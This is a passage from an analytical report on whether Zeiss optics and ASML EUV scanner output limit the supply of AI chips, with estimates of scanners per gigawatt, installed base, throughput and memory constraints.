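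The pace at Oberkochen may be a poor guide to how fast Zeiss can build, because that project consists of several buildings and Zeiss may have had less reason to hurry while orders were weak. With ASML's money and firm orders, Zeiss could probably build a single hall faster. But even a hall that took two years to build would open at the end of 2028, and its first optics would probably not reach finished scanners until 2030.

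Growth before then has to come mainly from buildings Zeiss already has or is constructing. Zeiss could put more polishing and measuring machines into existing rooms, run its machines for longer hours or reduce the number of correction rounds per mirror. These may be the quickest ways to keep a promise to expand further, if it can find the staff.

The new halls at Oberkochen could help raise scanner output from 2028, when ASML's plan first exceeds the old target of 90 scanners, but only if Zeiss can start making mirrors in them early in 2027. Halls that open in 2028 would mostly help in 2029 and 2030. ZEISS SMT says only that the remaining buildings will open step by step.

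ASML is planning for growth beyond that, and began building a second large campus in Eindhoven on 8 September 2026, Xinhua reports. It would be unlikely to build the campus if it thought Zeiss could never supply more than about 110 columns a year. But if construction goes at Oberkochen's pace, the first staff will not move in until November 2030, so the campus is better evidence of ASML's confidence in Zeiss for the 2030s than of supply in this decade.

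## What scanner output means for the supply of AI chips

ASML plans to raise its output from about 65 Low-NA scanners in 2026 to about 110 in 2028. The number of AI chips these scanners could make depends on how much scanner time the chips need, which Patel estimated in his March 2026 interview.

### From scanners to gigawatts

Patel counts AI chips by the power they draw. A gigawatt of AI chips is enough of them, with their memory, to fill a data centre that draws one gigawatt. His example is Rubin, the generation that Nvidia planned to release towards the end of 2026. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes three kinds of wafer, and each needs a different number of EUV passes (exposures of one whole wafer in an EUV scanner):

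| Wafers for one gigawatt | Number | EUV passes per wafer | Total EUV passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | up to 20 | up to 0.1 million |
| Memory (DRAM) | 170,000 | about 5 | about 0.8 million |
| All | 231,000 | | about 2 million |

"3 nm" and "5 nm" are manufacturing processes, and 3 nm is the newer one. Patel gives the wafer counts, the 20 passes for 3 nm and the total of 2 million. The other figures follow if a 5 nm wafer needs no more passes than a 3 nm wafer. In that case, memory accounts for about 40% of the scanner time.

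He assumes that a scanner exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 590,000 passes a year

Dividing 2 million by 590,000 gives 3.4 scanners, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. By his figures, those scanners cost about $1.2 billion and the data centre about $50 billion, so the price of scanners is unlikely to stop chipmakers from buying more.

### Yearly output and installed base

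The 3.5 scanners can make a gigawatt of chips every year for as long as they run, and Patel expects machines from 2020 to be still at work in 2030. The supply of chips therefore depends on the installed base, meaning all the EUV scanners working in chip factories. ASML's yearly output only determines how fast that base grows. If ASML ships 110 scanners in a year, it adds

110 / 3.5 ≈ 31 gigawatts

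to the amount of AI chips that the world could make each year.

Patel starts with 250 to 300 scanners and adds the deliveries he expects from ASML through 2030, for a total of about 700. That would be enough to make 200 gigawatts of chips a year if every scanner were used for AI. ASML now plans to deliver scanners faster than he forecast, so the table shows his calculation for several delivery paths, starting from 275 scanners.

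| Deliveries, 2026 to 2030 | Scanners at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year, if all served AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's path | about 705 | 201 |
| ASML's plan, then 110 a year | 755 | 216 |
| ASML's plan, then 30% growth a year | about 864 | 247 |
| 65 a year throughout | 600 | 171 |

ASML's plan raises the estimated supply of AI chips by only 7% if output then stays at 110 scanners a year. Even continued growth of 30% a year, which would be hard for Zeiss before 2030, raises it by less than a quarter. The effect is small because most of the scanners are the same in every case.

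For the same reason, a shortage of optics would slow the growth of chip supply but not stop it. If Zeiss could deliver at most 65 optical columns a year, the installed base would still more than double by the end of 2030, though chip output would be about a fifth lower than under ASML's plan.

Patel's starting figure may be too low. Zeiss had delivered optics for over 280 Low-NA systems by June 2024, and ASML sold roughly 65 more scanners by the end of 2025. Subtracting about 20 sets of optics that were still in ASML's factory in 2024 would give an installed base of around 325 scanners, unless chipmakers have retired the earliest machines. Fifty more scanners than Patel assumed would add 14 gigawatts, about as much as the change in ASML's plan.

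These totals are also rates for the end of 2030, and output over the whole year would be lower. ASML takes each scanner apart, ships it and rebuilds it at the customer's factory, which takes months. The research group Epoch AI estimates that about 16 weeks then pass between the making of a logic chip and the shipment of the finished AI chip. Many of the scanners ASML ships in 2030 will therefore add no AI computing power until 2031.

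### How fast the scanners work

Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is far below ASML's ratings. ASML (2026) said in its first-quarter results video that it had raised the NXE:3800E's throughput from 220 to 230 wafers an hour.

Those ratings assume a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre, which ASML's product page, *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E*, also gives. The dose is the light energy delivered to each square centimetre of the wafer, and a higher dose takes longer to deliver. For an older model, the NXE:3400C, ASML specifies at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 but only 135 at a dose of 30. Each wafer therefore takes about 21 seconds at the lower dose and 27 at the higher one, so each extra millijoule per square centimetre adds a little over half a second. If the relationship stays linear, the older scanner would drop to 75 wafers an hour at a dose of about 70.

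So 75 may be reasonable for an old scanner printing layers that need a lot of light, but it looks low as an average for 2030, when most installed scanners will be newer models. Patel said he was ignoring throughput improvements to keep the calculation simple.

If scanners averaged 150 wafers an hour, still only about two thirds of the NXE:3800E's rating, a gigawatt would need 1.75 scanners. The 700 scanners would then allow 400 gigawatts a year instead of 200, and 110 new ones would add 63 instead of 31. The assumed average affects these totals far more than any difference between the delivery paths in the table.

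ASML expects its next scanner to reach 260 wafers an hour, which should help with capacity around 2028, and a later model to reach 330 in 2031. The later gain comes from a stronger light source. According to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, ASML has raised the source's power from 600 to 1,000 watts in a pre-series machine, which shortens the exposure.

ASML also sells upgrades for scanners already in factories, so customers can increase output without waiting for new machines. Many upgrades are mainly software, so they raise productivity immediately and take little machine time, ASML (2026) said in its July results video. None of these software upgrades needs a new optical column from Zeiss. If ASML sped up 300 installed scanners by the same proportion as the NXE:3800E, which went from 220 to 230 wafers per hour, chipmakers would gain the equivalent of about 14 new scanners, or a fifth of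 ASML's expected Low-NA shipments for 2026.

High-NA scanners could save passes too. Intel has found that one High-NA exposure can replace three Low-NA exposures, according to Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*, who gives the current High-NA model's throughput as 175 wafers an hour. On such layers, one High-NA scanner does the work of

3 × 175 / 230 ≈ 2.3

of the newest Low-NA scanners. But Zeiss has to make much larger mirrors for it, so the saving in scanners is not an equal saving in Zeiss's work.

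ASML reports that makers of both logic and memory chips are using more EUV. Later generations of AI chips may therefore need more than 2 million passes per gigawatt, which would offset some of the gain in speed.

### The share that goes to AI

EUV scanners also print chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. AI chips accounted for about 20 to 25% of all EUV passes in 2025 and will account for about 30% by 2030, according to Haubert (2026), in *The Binding Constraint*, a press release from the energy-data company Enverus. At a 30% share, Patel's 200 gigawatts would fall to 60.

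The AI companies' plans look more ambitious against the lower figure of 60 gigawatts a year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants a gigawatt a week in 2030, or 52 a year. Patel calls that reasonable because it is about a quarter of 200 gigawatts, but it would be almost 90% of 60.

Enverus expects AI's growth to come mainly from new scanners, because chipmakers have already committed their existing capacity to other customers. Patel also says that no more capacity can be taken from phones and PCs. Yet he expects expensive memory to cut smartphone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027, which would free capacity for AI. The 30% share therefore reflects a forecast about prices more than a physical limit. If AI companies outbid phone makers and took half of all passes, they would get 100 gigawatts a year, based on Patel's total.

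Enverus's forecast for 2030 is much lower, at 25 gigawatts of AI chips a year, with a range of 18 to 35. If 30% of 700 scanners produced 25 gigawatts, each gigawatt would take more than eight scanners. The forecast looks too low compared with Patel's estimate that the United States alone is adding about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026, even though not all of that capacity holds AI chips.

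Epoch AI's figures allow a check on Patel's ratio that doesn't depend on scanner speed. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers on 3 to 5 nm processes for the chips of 2025. A gigawatt of Rubin takes 61,000 such wafers, so the total would have been enough for 52 to 57 gigawatts if all of it had gone to AI. Patel's 250 to 300 scanners would, at his ratio, support 71 to 86 gigawatts. The gap is not large for estimates this rough, and some scanners were used for newer processes that Epoch AI leaves out.

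### Could older processes fill the gap?

Chipmakers can make 7 nm chips with deep ultraviolet scanners alone, as China does. Patel's interviewer suggested that AI companies could use this older process if EUV scanners ran short, perhaps adding 50 or 100 gigawatts of computing capacity. He pointed out that Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs about 312 trillion operations a second, and the newer B100 a little over 1,000 trillion at the same numerical precision. Some of that threefold gain comes from better design, which engineers could apply to a new 7 nm chip.

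Patel answered that the comparison leaves out the losses from moving data between chips. A large model runs on many chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek spread one over 160. Data moves within a chip at tens of terabytes a second or more, between chips in the same rack at about one terabyte a second, and between racks at about a tenth of that. An older process fits less computing power on each chip, so more of the data has to move between chips, which is slower.

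His evidence is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips run some models about 20 times as fast as its older Hopper chips when users want quick answers, although Blackwell's raw speed is only two or three times Hopper's. But he adds that both chips use the same process node. The gain must therefore come from design and networking, and he concedes that engineers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips. His example is good evidence that connections matter, but it is little help in estimating how much performance a 7 nm chip would lose.

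The interviewer also asked about putting more pieces of silicon into one package, so that less data has to leave it. Huawei has done this with its Ascend chips. Patel replied that chipmakers can do the same with the newest processes, so the older chips would stay behind. Cooling and memory bandwidth also limit larger packages.

Switching the logic chips to 7 nm would reduce the number of EUV scanners needed per gigawatt from 3.5 to 1.3, on Patel's assumptions. The memory would still take about 0.8 million EUV passes per gigawatt. Each gigawatt would also support less computing, since older chips use more power for the same work. Any new 7 nm factories would need deep ultraviolet scanners, whose optics also come from Zeiss.

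Patel still thinks that AI companies might use older processes if computing power became valuable enough. This would be an expensive fallback, but it means that a shortage of EUV scanners is not an absolute limit on the supply of AI chips.

### Memory, factories and power

More scanners raise chip output only if the other inputs are also available, and in 2025 they were not. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and of its advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit. They used only about 12% of the advanced logic chips. Epoch AI concludes that memory and packaging were the main limits that year, and Enverus still named packaging as the main near-term limit in June 2026.

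Patel expects packaging to matter less over time because it is simpler to expand. For 2026 and 2027, he sees clean rooms as the biggest limit. Memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building factories, and a new one takes about two years to build. He doesn't expect meaningful new memory factories until late 2027 or 2028, so for now there is "nowhere to put the tools".

Chipmakers may also choose to expand slowly. Van Gerven reported in April that an executive at the chip designer Broadcom had called TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading-edge chips, a bottleneck. Van Gerven also wrote that the memory makers SK Hynix and Micron expected shortages until 2028 or even 2030. Memory makers could eventually produce much more memory with each pass through an EUV scanner by stacking cells in three dimensions. Patel expects this at the end of the decade or early in the next, after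 a large refit of the factories.

He thinks power and data centres are less likely to be the lasting limit, because companies can build them faster than chip factories. He says a data centre takes less than a year to build, and a chip factory two to three years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives longer estimates of one to three years for very large data centres, and four to five for one that Meta is building. The difference in construction time may therefore be small for the largest sites.

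Scanners could become the main limit sooner than Patel expects, since ASML's October warning of a shortfall already covers 2027. Chipmakers have little reason to order scanners they can't house, so they presumably expect to have the clean rooms by then. They may also be ordering early, or more than they need, because they fear a shortage.

### From chips to training

Scanner supply sets only an upper bound on the computing power available for training AI models, because the same chips also run finished models for users. Patel estimated in March that Anthropic would need about four more gigawatts within ten months to serve its growing number of customers, even if its research and training capacity stayed the same. Anthropic and OpenAI each had about 2 to 2.5 gigawatts in total at the time.

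A chip shortage need not reduce AI training in proportion, because companies can shift chips from serving customers to training. A company that expects a new model to make money could serve fewer customers for a while, or charge them more. Each year's production also adds to the chips already in data centres, so a year of slow scanner deliveries would affect the total only gradually.

A single training run uses little of this capacity. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A million H100s, enough to fill a data centre of roughly a gigawatt, could complete 10²⁶ operations in about three days, assuming they ran at 40% of full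 speed.

Kaplan also holds that better methods for building and training models have accounted for most of the recent growth in their capabilities. If so, models could keep improving at a good pace even if scanners ran short. But researchers need chips to find and test better methods, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A scanner shortage could therefore slow progress by limiting experiments, even if companies have enough chips for the final training run.
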